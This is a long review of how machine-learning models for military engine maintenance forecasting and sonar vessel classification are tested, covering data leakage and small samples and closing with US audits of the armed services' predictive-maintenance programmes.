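The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. On FD001 its root-mean-square error was 13.28 cycles. The error was 14.44 cycles for a version that processes the sequence in both directions, 15.54 for a random forest (the average of many decision trees), and 15.62 for an LSTM with an added pattern-detecting layer.

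Training starts from random values, so each run gives a slightly different model. Ürgen and Altınel trained their model five more times, and the errors ranged from 13.06 to 14.82, with an average of 13.86. One of the five runs did worse than the two-directional model, for which they report a single result. The new model may well be better, but its lead of about one cycle could partly be due to chance.

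On FD004, which has six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, the root-mean-square error rose by 18% to 15.71 cycles. NASA's score rose from 320 to 1,534, partly because FD004 has more test engines. The average penalty per engine almost doubled, from 3.2 to 6.2. Since this penalty grew much more than the root-mean-square error, the harder conditions probably produced a few badly wrong forecasts.

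The model's forecasts on FD001 were early by an average of only 0.12 cycles, although Ürgen and Altınel call it risk-averse. They trained it to reduce squared error, which treats early and late forecasts alike, and used NASA's score only to grade it afterwards. They also note that its forecasts for the healthiest engines tended to be too low. Since the overall average error was near zero, its forecasts were probably a little too high on average for the more worn engines, the ones for which a late forecast is dangerous.

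They also tested an alert for engines within 30 cycles of failure, which they consider enough time to obtain parts and schedule the work. The model caught 24 of the 25 engines that were this close to failure and raised false alarms on two of the other 75, so 92% of its alerts were correct. At the same error rates, that share would fall to about 27% if only 1% of engines were this close to failure.

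The military claim rests entirely on a "what-if" tool that simulates combat. A user picks one of the FD001 test engines and sets a stress multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. The tool alters the sensor readings, with larger effects on the hot core of the engine than on the fan, and applies an extra wear formula. For one engine, a multiplier of 1.45 cut the forecast from 121.6 cycles to 48. Ürgen and Altınel chose FD001 because its constant conditions isolate the effect of the multiplier, but this limits the simulated combat to sea-level conditions. The 48-cycle figure follows from the formula they chose, and they did not compare it with wear measured on a real engine.

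### From a forecast to a maintenance schedule

A planner has to turn forecasts into dates for inspections and replacements. Chen and Liu gave this job to two programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Both use the failure probabilities from the forecasting model. One decides whether to replace the engine now, and the other decides how many cycles to wait before the next inspection, up to 50. In training, the first program received a higher reward for replacing an engine late in its life and a large penalty if the engine failed. The second received a higher reward for longer gaps between inspections, unless the next inspection fell too close to failure.

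Chen and Liu tested the pair on 130 simulated engines from FD002. They set the cost of a replacement at 1 unit in the last five cycles of an engine's life, 2 or 3 units somewhat earlier, and 10 units with more than 20 cycles left. A failure cost 20 units. The pair replaced all 130 engines before failure, with 8.4 cycles left on average, and inspected them about every 33 cycles. The total cost was 277 units.

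For comparison, Chen and Liu used the same forecasts with fixed thresholds and an inspection after every cycle. Replacing engines when the forecast fell to 12 cycles prevented every failure but cost 452 units, because it discarded too much useful life. A threshold of 6 cost 342 units, and four engines failed. Based on their published counts, the best threshold was 7, which would have cost 337 units with two failures. The two programs cost about 18% less than that.

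The figure of 277 also comes from a good run. Over ten runs on FD002, an average of 0.5 of the 130 engines failed per run, or about one in 260. The ranking of the simple rules depends on the cost of a failure. A threshold of 6 is cheaper than a threshold of 12 when a failure costs 20 units, but more expensive when it costs over 47.5. An engine failure on a combat aircraft could easily cost more than that relative to a well-timed replacement. The costs exclude inspections, so the longer gaps between them would save more money.

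The simulation assumes that a new engine is always ready, but a military fleet may wait months for parts. Koutas and Straub treat ordering as a separate decision. A spare arrives a fixed time after the order, and the planner weighs the cost of storing it if it comes early against the cost of an idle machine if it comes late. They also point out that learned programs like Chen and Liu's need a lot of data and give little insight into their decisions, which is why engineers usually prefer simple rules for safety-critical equipment.

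### Compressors from real airliners

Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, studied a compressor in the system that provides air for the cabin and for anti-icing. They used records from commercial aircraft in service, supplied by the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, and found 18 complete histories, from installation to removal.

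The first difficulty for Zhang and colleagues was that no sensor's readings clearly showed wear. The most useful signal was the surge margin, which measures how far the compressor is from unstable airflow. It shrinks over thousands of hours as the blades erode, but it changes by about as much between climb and descent on a single flight. To expose the long-term trend, they kept only the readings from climb and cruise and averaged them over many flights.

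The second difficulty for Zhang and colleagues was that compressors of the same design had very different lifespans. They trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft, which lasted about 6,300 and 6,900 flight hours. On a compressor from another aircraft that lasted 6,600 hours, the model's average error was 128 hours. On one that lasted 11,300 hours, the error was 1,952 hours, because the model's predictions were based on a lifespan of about 6,600 hours. They then estimated each compressor's lifespan from the early decline in its surge margin. This cut the error to 1,149 hours, and a different type of model reduced it to 761.

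They also trained on 17 compressors and tested on the eighteenth, repeating this until each had been the test case. The average error was 412 flight hours, compared with 1,276 for the version without the lifespan estimate. For an aircraft that flies ten hours a day, 412 hours is about six weeks. Errors ranged from 46 to 1,283 hours, with nine compressors below 200 and four above 800. A planner who receives a forecast would need to know whether its error is likely to be large, and an unsteady early trend in the surge margin gives some warning of this.

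An airline would probably see larger errors than these. The model forecasts the fraction of life that remains, and Zhang and colleagues converted it to hours by multiplying by the compressor's true lifespan. An airline would have to estimate that lifespan while the compressor was still flying. For one compressor that lasted 9,665 hours, the early estimate was 21% too high. With that estimate, even a perfect forecast that half its life remained would have overstated the remaining life by about 1,000 hours.

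Each forecast came with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In tests on three compressors, the ranges contained it 93%, 97% and 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but each percentage comes from many successive forecasts for a single compressor, which tend to share the same error. Three compressors are also too few to show that the ranges would be as reliable across a fleet.

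### Failures that are missing from the data

Sliding windows can make a small data set look large. Ürgen and Altınel divided the records of FD001's 100 training engines into 15,731 windows, but those records contained only 100 failures. Real fleets provide far fewer. Even if a model caught all 18 failures in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

Even the 18 compressor histories may contain no failures in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues call them run-to-failure records but identified them through planned removals. The model therefore forecasts when an airline would remove a compressor. If airlines remove compressors with 500 usable hours left, the model's forecasts of failure will also be 500 hours early, but they will look accurate when tested against the same removal dates. Successful maintenance makes this problem worse over time, because later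 models can't be trained on failures that were prevented.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that military maintenance software may acquire a survivor bias, because a catastrophic failure can destroy both the aircraft and its data. A model trained on data from the surviving aircraft would then underestimate the faults that caused others to crash.

A squadron may also move from training flights to low patrols over salt water, and its engines may then wear in ways that the old data do not show. FD004 includes six operating conditions, but the training and test engines share the same six, so a good result is little evidence of how a model would perform under a seventh. The compressor that lasted 11,300 hours is better evidence. The original model's forecast for it was wrong by 1,952 hours, even though the part and the type of work had not changed.

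These tests also cannot show how a model would handle a new kind of fault. The four main C-MAPSS sets contain at most two kinds, both of which worsen gradually. A model trained on them will still estimate the remaining life of an engine with a cracked disc or a blocked fuel line, and the estimate may look normal. Developers can add a second program that flags readings unlike any in the training data. This would help detect the blocked fuel line if the blockage changed a pressure or temperature reading, but not a crack that affects none of the 21 sensors until the disc breaks.

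## Laboratory tests of models that recognise vessels by sound

Tests of sonar models share two weaknesses with tests of engine models. Training and test data can overlap, and both may lack the cases that matter most. The missing cases are new kinds of fault in the engine data and submarines in the public collections of underwater sound.

### From propeller noise to a score for each class

A ship's engine, gears and propeller make repeated movements, each of which puts sound into the water at its own frequency. If a shaft turns twice a second and drives a five-bladed propeller, the recording may contain a tone at 2 hertz (cycles per second), another at 10 hertz from the passing blades, and multiples of both. Pumps and generators add more tones. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) shows two recordings of one ship from separate passages that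 share tones at 17, 34, 42, 50 and 59 hertz.

Sonar analysts could extract such tones before machine learning. *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the methods. LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording) displays steady tones as lines on a chart. DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) measures how often the propeller's hiss gets louder and softer, which gives the shaft and blade rates. An analyst who finds a shaft rate of 2 hertz and a blade rate of 10 hertz can work out that the propeller has five blades, and a colleague can check the calculation.

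A neural network usually starts from a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and brightness for loudness. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) cut their recordings into five-second samples and, for one kind of spectrogram, divided each sample into overlapping windows of 512 measurements. At 20,000 measurements a second, a window lasts about 0.026 seconds, which is too short to separate tones less than about 39 hertz apart. The lines at 2 and 10 hertz therefore merge, although the beat of the propeller may still appear as flicker from one window to the next. They also tried the Mel spectrogram, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, with finer steps at low pitches. It gave better results with every network they tested on their own data.

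The network then treats the spectrogram as an image. Hashemi and colleagues took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on ship sounds. The network produces one raw number for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these into scores that add up to 100%. For a class with the raw number *z*, the score is *e*^*z* divided by the sum of *e*^*z* over all classes. Suppose the raw numbers are 2 for cargo ship, 1 for tanker, 0 for tug, 0 for passenger ship and −1 for background noise. The scores are then 59%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 3%, and the software reports a cargo ship. It would also give a submarine one of these five labels, because the scores must add up to 100% whatever made the sound.

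### The same ship in different water

Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026) explain in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* that distance, depth, the speed of sound at each depth, and reflections from the seabed and surface all change a ship's sound before it reaches the sensor. Sound travels faster in warmer water. The Gulf of St Lawrence has a cold layer at middle depths in summer and ice in winter, so a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) there may record the same ship quite differently in August and in February.

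Reflection from the surface leaves gaps in the spectrogram. Sound reaches the hydrophone both directly and by bouncing off the surface, which inverts the wave. The two waves therefore weaken or cancel each other at frequencies where the reflected path is longer by a whole number of wavelengths. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (Domingos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this effect, known as Lloyd's mirror. If a ship's propeller is 5 metres deep and the hydrophone is 100 metres deep and 500 metres away, the reflected path is about 1.96 metres longer and the lowest gap is at about 765 hertz (1,500 metres per second ÷ 1.96 metres). When the ship is a kilometre away, the lowest gap is at about 1,500 hertz.

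A submarine 50 metres down and 500 metres away would have the lowest gap in its spectrogram at about 77 hertz, so the spectrogram would look different from a surface ship's even if the two had identical machinery. Domingos and colleagues built a filter that weakens this pattern of gaps, and it improved the classification of ships by two to three percentage points on DeepShip and VTUAD, two public collections of ship sound. They left some of the pattern in because it carries information about the depth of the source, a clue to a ship's size.

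Distance also removes high frequencies. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) describes a model with 96 adjustable frequency filters, trained on VTUAD. In recordings of ships up to 2 kilometres away, roughly the lowest 60 filters helped the model tell a tug from background noise. In recordings that included ships up to 4 kilometres away, only about the lowest 10 did so reliably. An earlier model classified about 94% of clips correctly when it handled one range of distances at a time, but only 84% when the ranges were mixed.

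Elsborg and colleagues raised the figure for mixed distances to 96.6%. Data on the water, such as its temperature and salinity, seemed to help, since adding them to a simpler version of the model raised its accuracy from 91.6% to 96.3%. These numbers depend on how the clips were divided between training and testing, although they look good enough for practical use.

### What happens when the test ships are new

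VTUAD consists of one-second clips already divided into training and test sets. Hashemi and colleagues found that this division appears to be random. A tug's ten-minute passage yields 600 clips. If 80% of these are randomly assigned to the training set, about 96% of the test clips will have the second just before or after them in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising that tug on that day, without recognising tugs in general. The water temperature may even help it identify the day. Elsborg and colleagues do not describe keeping each vessel's clips in the same set, so their 96.6% is probably affected by this kind of data leakage.

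Hashemi and colleagues propose three rules to prevent it. Recordings of the same vessel should all go into one set, and so should background noise recorded on the same day. Anyone who publishes the data should also publish how they divided it, so that others can test their models in the same way.

UniqueShip, a new collection built to follow these rules, has 2,460 hours of ship sound from 4,218 vessels and 977 hours of background noise. Two hydrophones about 100 metres deep in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver, made the recordings between 2016 and 2023. The labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system on which ships broadcast their identity, type and position. The collection includes a ship's sound only if the ship was within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone and no other ship was close by. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military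 research, supported the work.

The table shows the results Hashemi and colleagues got when they applied their rules. All the figures are for Mel spectrograms and the same network, Swin, averaged over five different divisions of the data.

| Collection | Vessels | Hours | Accuracy with leakage | Accuracy without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 47 | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD (ships within 4 km) | 93 | 17 | 89% | 42% |
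| UniqueShip (balanced set) | 3,175 | 213 | 83% | 67% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 25% on DeepShip's four classes and 20% on the five classes of the other two datasets. Accuracy fell furthest on VTUAD, probably because this version has only five tankers and nine passenger ships. A test set with a tenth of the vessels may contain a single tanker, which the model has to recognise after training on three or four others. The random division of DeepShip also kept longer recordings whole, so fewer neighbouring seconds were split between the training and test sets.

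Even when no vessel appears in both the training and test data, a test on a small collection can mislead. Accuracy on DeepShip varied by about 8 percentage points between splits of the data, because each split tested the model on a different handful of ships. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, also kept DeepShip's training and test vessels separate and reached 68% with a network pretrained on general audio, using 30-second clips instead of five-second ones. Better models and longer clips may therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but not enough to match the results of over 90% reported for DeepShip.

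Leakage can also affect the choice of model. On UniqueShip's plain spectrograms, a network called ViT scored 83% and Swin 78% when the same ships appeared in training and testing. With the ships kept apart, both scored 62%. Choosing ViT based on the leaky test would have rewarded its ability to memorise ships.

The best leak-free result on UniqueShip, 66.5%, comes from a set with equal amounts of cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background. The network recognised background fairly easily, but when a recording contained a ship, it named the type correctly about 62% of the time. It often confused tankers with cargo ships.

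To find out what made a ship hard to classify, Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict when the network would be right, using facts about the ship but not its sound. A program that always predicted success would have been correct 61.7% of the time. Knowing the ship's distance raised this only to 61.8%, while knowing its length raised it to 67.8%. Within 2 kilometres, the kind of ship matters much more than how far away it is. The test cannot show whether this holds at the longer distances at which a navy would want to detect a submarine.

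### More ships or more hours

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how much a larger collection of recordings would improve accuracy. Doubling the number of vessels, with five hours of sound per class, raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Doubling the hours, with the number of vessels fixed at 3,175, raised it by only 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Recording a new tug helps the network to separate what tugs have in common from what is specific to one, while another hour of a tug already in the collection mostly repeats the same engine and propeller. Even so, if each doubling of the number of vessels kept adding 2.5 percentage points, the network would need more than nine doublings, or about two million vessels, to go from 66.5% to 90%. Progress on that scale would also have to come from better methods.

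Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether extra data helps. Their collection, ONCship, has 4,521 hours of sound from six hydrophone stations in western Canada. They added parts of it to DeepShip's training set, leaving out recordings of vessels already in DeepShip. Their best model's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.4% with recordings from the stations used for DeepShip, and to 68.9% with recordings from other stations. These gains are smaller than the variation between training runs, and an older type of network did slightly worse with the extra data.

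### Why these results do not carry over to submarines

AIS labels only ships that broadcast their identity, which a submerged submarine does not do. A submarine's designers also try to keep its machinery quiet, and its crew can slow down to make less noise, whereas a cargo ship has little reason to do either. ONCship includes a "Military" label, but it covers only about 11 of more than 3,100 labelled hours, all from vessels that were broadcasting.

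Labelling recordings by AIS could make a model worse at finding submarines. Hashemi and colleagues counted a recording as background if AIS showed no ship within 8 kilometres. If a submarine passed the hydrophone during that time, its sound was labelled background, and the network was trained to treat it as empty sea. The researchers found many ships mislabelled this way in background stretches longer than 22 hours, and removed those stretches.

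The conditions differ too. UniqueShip leaves out recordings with two or more ships close to the hydrophone, but a submarine may pass through a busy shipping lane. A sonobuoy crew may also need to detect a faint sound from much more than 2 kilometres away.

The 67% figure does not establish an upper limit for submarines. A submarine's machinery may differ so much from a merchant ship's that a model trained on the right examples could classify a clearly detected submarine more easily than a tanker. The public data contain no labelled cases that would test this.

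### Recordings that navies do not publish

Navies almost certainly have their own recordings of submarines, so a naval model could do much better than any public one. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, list data security among the reasons why researchers have so little underwater sound to work with. But the existence of secret recordings is not evidence that a model trained on them works.

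Outsiders can reasonably infer that a navy's data, unlike UniqueShip's, probably consist of many hours of recordings from few vessels. A navy can record its own submarines at length during exercises, but it may have only a few encounters with some foreign ones. The UniqueShip results suggest that the number of vessels matters more than the hours of recording. Having few vessels also makes testing hard. If a navy keeps five submarines out of training and the model recognises all five, the model's true miss rate on such submarines could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

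Keeping the training and test vessels separate doesn't suit every naval purpose, though. If a foreign class has five submarines and a navy has recorded them all, it may want a model that recognises those five boats. The model should then be trained on some encounters with each boat and tested on others. Splitting seconds from one encounter between the training and test sets would still be leakage.

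An outsider can ask how many submarines and separate encounters a test included, whether the model had trained on any of them, and how many false alarms it raised per hour. A navy might refuse to answer because the number of recordings is itself secret. It could still let an independent tester with security clearance check how the data was split between training and testing, without publishing any recordings.

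### Recognising a ship from an earlier passage

Tyagi tested a model on merchant ships. The model compared a recording with a library of earlier passages and ranked them by similarity. The library held 98 passages from 40 ships, none of which the model had trained on. The correct ship came first in 25% of 96 searches and appeared in the top ten in 53%. An automatic comparison of tones, without a neural network, put the correct ship first in 26%. Combining the two methods raised this to 35%.

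Before Tyagi checked the recordings for duplicates, the same network appeared to rank the correct ship first in 41% of searches. Some files with different catalogue numbers came from the same passage, so the network was matching a passage with itself. The duplicates affected the results more than the choice between the two methods did.

Cao and colleagues got better results on an easier task. Their model had to identify which of 50 vessels had made a sound, after training on examples from all of them. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing, and the correct vessel was among its top five answers about 70% of the time. Tyagi's model could add a new ship to those it recognised without further training, which is closer to what a crew would need after a first encounter.

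Training such a model requires repeated recordings of the same ship, because they show which parts of its sound stay the same from one passage to the next. Of the 646 ships in Tyagi's training data, 500 had only one recording. Tyagi concludes that future collections should seek ships recorded on several independent days. Hashemi and colleagues instead advise collecting more vessels, but their task was to recognise types of ship.

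### Vessels that fit no known class

A model that ranks known ships also needs a way to detect when none of them matches. The usual method is to set a minimum similarity, but Tyagi's results show that this is difficult. At the threshold where both error rates were equal, the model rejected 26% of correct matches and accepted 26% of incorrect ones. A ship not in the library would therefore seem to match about 25 of its 98 passages. Tyagi did not set a threshold for use at sea and recommends the model only for giving an analyst a shortlist.

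*Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes a classifier that can decline to answer. It sorts killer whale calls into five ecotypes, or distinct populations, and reports a call as "Unassigned" if the highest score is below a threshold. The model adjusts its scores by temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by a constant before applying the softmax formula. Developers choose the constant to make the scores well calibrated on a separate set of recordings. In the earlier example, dividing by 2 would lower the score for a cargo ship from 59% to 39%.

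The developers set that threshold using calls that human experts had identified as killer whales without giving an ecotype, often because the calls were distant or weak. The threshold therefore accounts for poor recordings of familiar animals. It might not catch a loud, clear sound from a new source, such as an unfamiliar submarine, because a network can give a high score to a sound unlike anything in its training. The developers also chose the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which would be a poor choice for a navy if submarines are rare and missed detections and false alarms have very different consequences.

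Even a well-calibrated score does not show an operator which tones led to it. *From Signals to Evidence* describes a model that also reports its estimates of the shaft rate, blade rate and machinery tones, which an operator could compare with the sonar display. The model combines an audio network with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers have tested it only on simulated recordings of four vessels. They caution that a convincing explanation may not reflect the evidence a model used. They also cite a test of nine general-purpose audio models on underwater sounds, in which the best model chose the exact class 13.1% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing.

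### Moving to new waters

Spadon and colleagues examined 908,072 recordings, each about 11 minutes long, from 20 stations off Atlantic Canada. Their models judged whether AIS showed a ship within 50 kilometres. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a recording with a ship gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 50%. The result was 66.1% when recordings from every station could appear in training, and 61.2% at stations new to the model.

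Both figures are low, partly because a ship 50 kilometres away may be inaudible and partly because the models used only five simple measurements of each recording. A stronger model might do much better. The gap of about five points is more informative because it appeared consistently when Spadon and colleagues compared the same recordings under both tests. Training on recordings from more stations did not clearly close the gap.

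The share of recordings with a ship nearby ranged from 0.5% to 99.8%, depending on the station and season. Because this share varies so much, a navy that moves a model from a busy strait to the open ocean would have to reconsider the alert threshold, even if the model recognised ships equally well in both places.

Tyagi found a larger loss when he moved his model from recordings made in Brazil and Spain to a Canadian hydrophone. After he trained it further on 90 ships from the new hydrophone, it became better at finding those ships. In 17 searches for seven other ships, it never ranked the correct ship first. Seven ships are too few to measure the loss precisely, but the result does not support using a library of ship sounds from one sensor network on another. It also suggests that quickly retraining a model on local sounds, even in flight, may help only with the vessels included in the retraining.

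Part of the problem is that models can recognise the recording equipment. When Tyagi mixed Spanish and Brazilian recordings in one library, a true match among the Spanish ships outscored a false one 86% of the time. With only Spanish recordings in the library, this fell to 56%, close to guessing. The model had been ruling out many wrong ships because their recordings came from different equipment. A naval model could do the same if, for example, all its submarine recordings came from one type of sonobuoy and all its merchant ship recordings came from another.

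### Finding echoes with active sonar

*Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) explains that active sonar can help to locate and track a target that passive sonar has detected. Active sonar also works on a target that makes no sound. Zhang, Zhang and Yang found no open collections of active-sonar data, so they used transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one task to another. They took a network trained on a large collection of sounds in air and trained it further on simulated underwater echoes.

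The simulated sonar sent out a pulse that swept between 2,000 and 3,000 hertz and picked up echoes with a ring of four hydrophones. The targets were 1 to 5 kilometres away. To find the distance, the researchers cut each 15-second recording into one-second segments, and the network identified which contained an echo. Each segment spans 750 metres, so the distance is rough unless the segments overlap. A separate network worked out the direction from small differences in the sound at the four hydrophones.

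The distance network found 89.5% of the segments that contained an echo when the echo had ten times the power of the noise, and 83.7% when the noise had ten times the power of the echo. The average error in direction rose from just under 1 degree to just under 2, while the error of a standard method rose from about 3 degrees to 21. The comparison may overstate the network's advantage, because neighbouring hydrophones were about 3.5 metres apart, or several wavelengths of the pulse, and standard methods easily confuse one direction with another at that spacing.

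Direction was harder to judge in shallow water, where there are more reflections, and with several targets. With three targets, the average error was 7.4 degrees, which would place a target 5 kilometres away about 650 metres to one side of its true position. A torpedo or a second pattern of sonobuoys might therefore start searching in the wrong place.

Zhang, Zhang and Yang report how many echoes the network found but not its false alarm rate at that setting, so a crew could not tell how many empty segments it would flag. They also did not test the same network without its training on sounds in air, so the benefit of transfer learning is unmeasured. The training and test echoes came from the same kind of simulation, in which the sea was simpler than a real one. The network also only had to detect echoes. Rocks, wrecks and whales return echoes too, so a crew would still have to decide which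 ones came from a submarine.

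## Audits and service records of predictive maintenance

Laboratory tests compare a forecast with a known date of failure. An armed force also needs to know whether its units replace parts because of forecasts, and whether the equipment then breaks down less often. In 2022, two US audit bodies found that units did not regularly replace parts in response to forecasts and that most of the military services had no settled way to measure the results.

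### Twenty years of policy and few replaced parts

In 2002, the Department of Defense told the services to develop predictive maintenance, and it repeated the order more formally in 2007. GAO found that most of the activity came in the few years before its 2022 report. The Army began putting sensors on Apache helicopters in 2005, but the Air Force started in 2016, and the Navy's work on surface ships and the Marine Corps' work on trucks began as pilot projects in 2020. By June 2022, the Navy had tested crew responses to predictive alerts on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason.

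The DoD Inspector General's office originally meant to check whether predictive maintenance had met its goals for cost and availability. While planning the audit, its staff learned that the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance, so they examined the extent of implementation instead. They found that the department had not fully implemented it on any weapon system, and they did not determine whether it had met its goals.

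Some Army officials told GAO that they still considered predictive maintenance somewhat experimental. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any of their aircraft, which limits the possible savings. If a squadron replaces a pump every 500 hours whatever its condition, and also inspects it after every alert, the alerts add to its work. They may still prevent a failure between replacements, but the squadron saves labour only if it trusts the data enough to change the 500-hour interval. An Army unit in Hawaii made a similar change in 2018, when it adjusted the schedule for oil changes and other tasks on its trucks and saved 6,100 hours of work in a year.

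The Inspector General also found that the department had no standard way to mark parts that mechanics removed because of a forecast. Suppose a squadron sends 100 pumps to a depot, 30 of them removed because of forecasts, and the depot finds that 25 of the 100 still work. If nobody marked the 30, the depot can't tell how many of the 25 working pumps were among them, so the precision of the forecasts could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

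### Plans came before measurements

GAO made 16 recommendations, four to each of the four services. As of August 2026, GAO listed nine as closed and seven as open. The table gives the dates of the actions that satisfied GAO.

| Recommendation | Army | Navy | Marine Corps | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge | Closed (February 2024) | Closed (January 2025) | Closed (January 2025) | Closed (April 2023) |
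| Write a plan with milestones | Closed (April 2024) | Closed (October 2024) | Open | Closed (May 2023) |
| Set measurable goals | Open | Closed (October 2024) | Open | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Closed (April 2025) | Open | Open |

Six of the seven open recommendations concern measurement. The Air Force had expected to set its measures by December 2025 and its reporting procedures by June 2026. The Army expected its first permanent programmes in the 2027 fiscal year. GAO last updated all seven entries in January 2026, when none of the three services had sent it anything new.

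A closed recommendation is weak evidence that aircraft break down less often, because a service can satisfy GAO by naming an office or publishing a plan. The Navy is the exception, since it now has a dashboard and reports results annually.

In 2022 the Navy aimed to cut reactive maintenance on the F/A-18 fighter to 20% of the total, but a squadron could reach that target without preventing any failures. Suppose it does 50 reactive repairs and 50 planned jobs. If alerts add 150 needless replacements to the planned work, the reactive share falls from 50% to 20%, although just as many things break. The Navy's later plans include unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. Needless replacements would not improve the first measure, and would improve the second only if the new parts lasted longer.

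### Savings and avoided accidents

The services gave GAO many examples of success. All the figures in the table are their own.

| Equipment | Reported result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided; 5,324 maintenance hours freed | Six years |
| Army CH-47 Chinook helicopters | $24 million in costs avoided; 6,237 maintenance hours freed | Not given |
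| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime; 69% fewer maintenance hours | 18 months |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | About 29 emergency landings avoided | Since fiscal year 2016 |
| Navy F/A-18 and EA-18G jets | About 80% fewer physiological episodes | Since 2019 |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance avoided, worth $1.2 million | Under two years |
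| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million saved | Two years |

The evidence is most convincing where mechanics could inspect the part. On the H-1 helicopters, they replaced cracked and contaminated bearings before failure, and the cracks were visible evidence that the alerts were right. The Apache gearbox that might have failed within hours is a similar case. The Army counts four serious aircraft accidents avoided, but it is easier to confirm a defect by inspection than to establish that it would have caused an accident. The pilot might have noticed the vibration and landed, or another check might have found the fault first. An estimate of 29 emergency landings avoided depends on the same kind of guess about each landing.

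Avoided costs are harder to assess because they are estimates of spending that did not happen. The Army's figures work out to about $40,000 avoided for every hour freed on the Black Hawk but less than $4,000 on the Chinook. The C-5 figure is about $14,000. An hour of a mechanic's labor costs much less than any of these, so most of the money must be something else, probably spare parts or aircraft time. Some of the calculations may count the full price of a gearbox as saved, and others only the extra damage that a failure would have caused.

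### Why a fall in failures does not identify its cause

In a physiological episode, a pilot's performance drops because of a problem such as low oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure. The Navy recorded 13 episodes on its F/A-18s and related jets in the 2010 fiscal year and 165 in 2017. In 2019 it introduced the Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool, which applies predictive maintenance to these aircraft, and it later reported that episodes had fallen by about 80%. If the Navy measured the fall from the 2017 figure, about 33 episodes a year remained, more than twice as many as in 2010.

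The tool may well have caused much of the decline, since worn parts in the air supply are a plausible cause of such episodes. But militaries tend to try several remedies at once for a problem this dangerous. If the Navy also redesigned parts, trained crews differently or flew fewer hours, the number could have fallen without the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects.

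Failures can also fall by chance, an effect called regression to the mean, because services often start with the parts that have been failing. Air Force officials told GAO that they chose components partly by which ones reduced availability most. Suppose 20 types of part each fail 10 times a year on average. In any one year, the worst of them will probably fail about 16 times by chance. If a squadron picks that part for predictive maintenance, it should expect about 10 failures the next year, a fall of nearly 40%, even if the forecasts are useless.

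A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose one squadron gets the software and its unscheduled maintenance falls from 1,000 hours a year to 600, while a similar squadron without it goes from 1,000 to 750 over the same year. The first squadron could truthfully report saving 400 hours, but the best estimate of the software's effect is 150. Choosing by lottery which squadrons get the software would make it less likely that they differed from the start. By contrast, Air Force officials said the B-1 and KC-135 got predictive maintenance early partly because the officers responsible for them wanted it, and such officers may improve maintenance in other ways.

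The Army could have roughly compared Chinooks that had sensors with those that didn't, without running a new experiment. By February 2022 it had installed sensors on at least 65% of its Chinooks, so up to 35% may have had none. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups were of similar age and did similar flying. Pooling records with allies could help with the shortage of failures to learn from. Britain's Royal Air Force also flies Chinooks fitted with vibration monitoring, so both forces would have more gearbox alerts to check against what mechanics found.

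Army officials told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits of predictive maintenance but lacked the measures and historical data to show cause and effect.

### PANDA, the Air Force's official tool

PANDA, short for Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, is the largest of these programmes with a public record. In 2023 the U.S. Air Force made it the system of record, or official tool, for predictive maintenance. By then 16 aircraft communities across all nine of the service's major commands used it.

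The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA*, a guide for prospective users, lists models based on past failures and models based on sensor data. According to C3 AI, a sensor model is trained on data from healthy aircraft only and learns to predict a chosen sensor's reading from the sensors around it. If a valve starts to stick, the temperature downstream drifts away from the predicted value, and a large enough gap triggers an alert.

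This design avoids the shortage of recorded failures, because healthy flights are plentiful. The company used records of 5,000 flights by the B-1 bomber, the first aircraft it worked on, and built 29 models for 11 kinds of failure. But a gap between predicted and actual readings shows only that something is unusual, and an unfamiliar but harmless way of flying might also produce one. Someone still has to judge how long the part will last.

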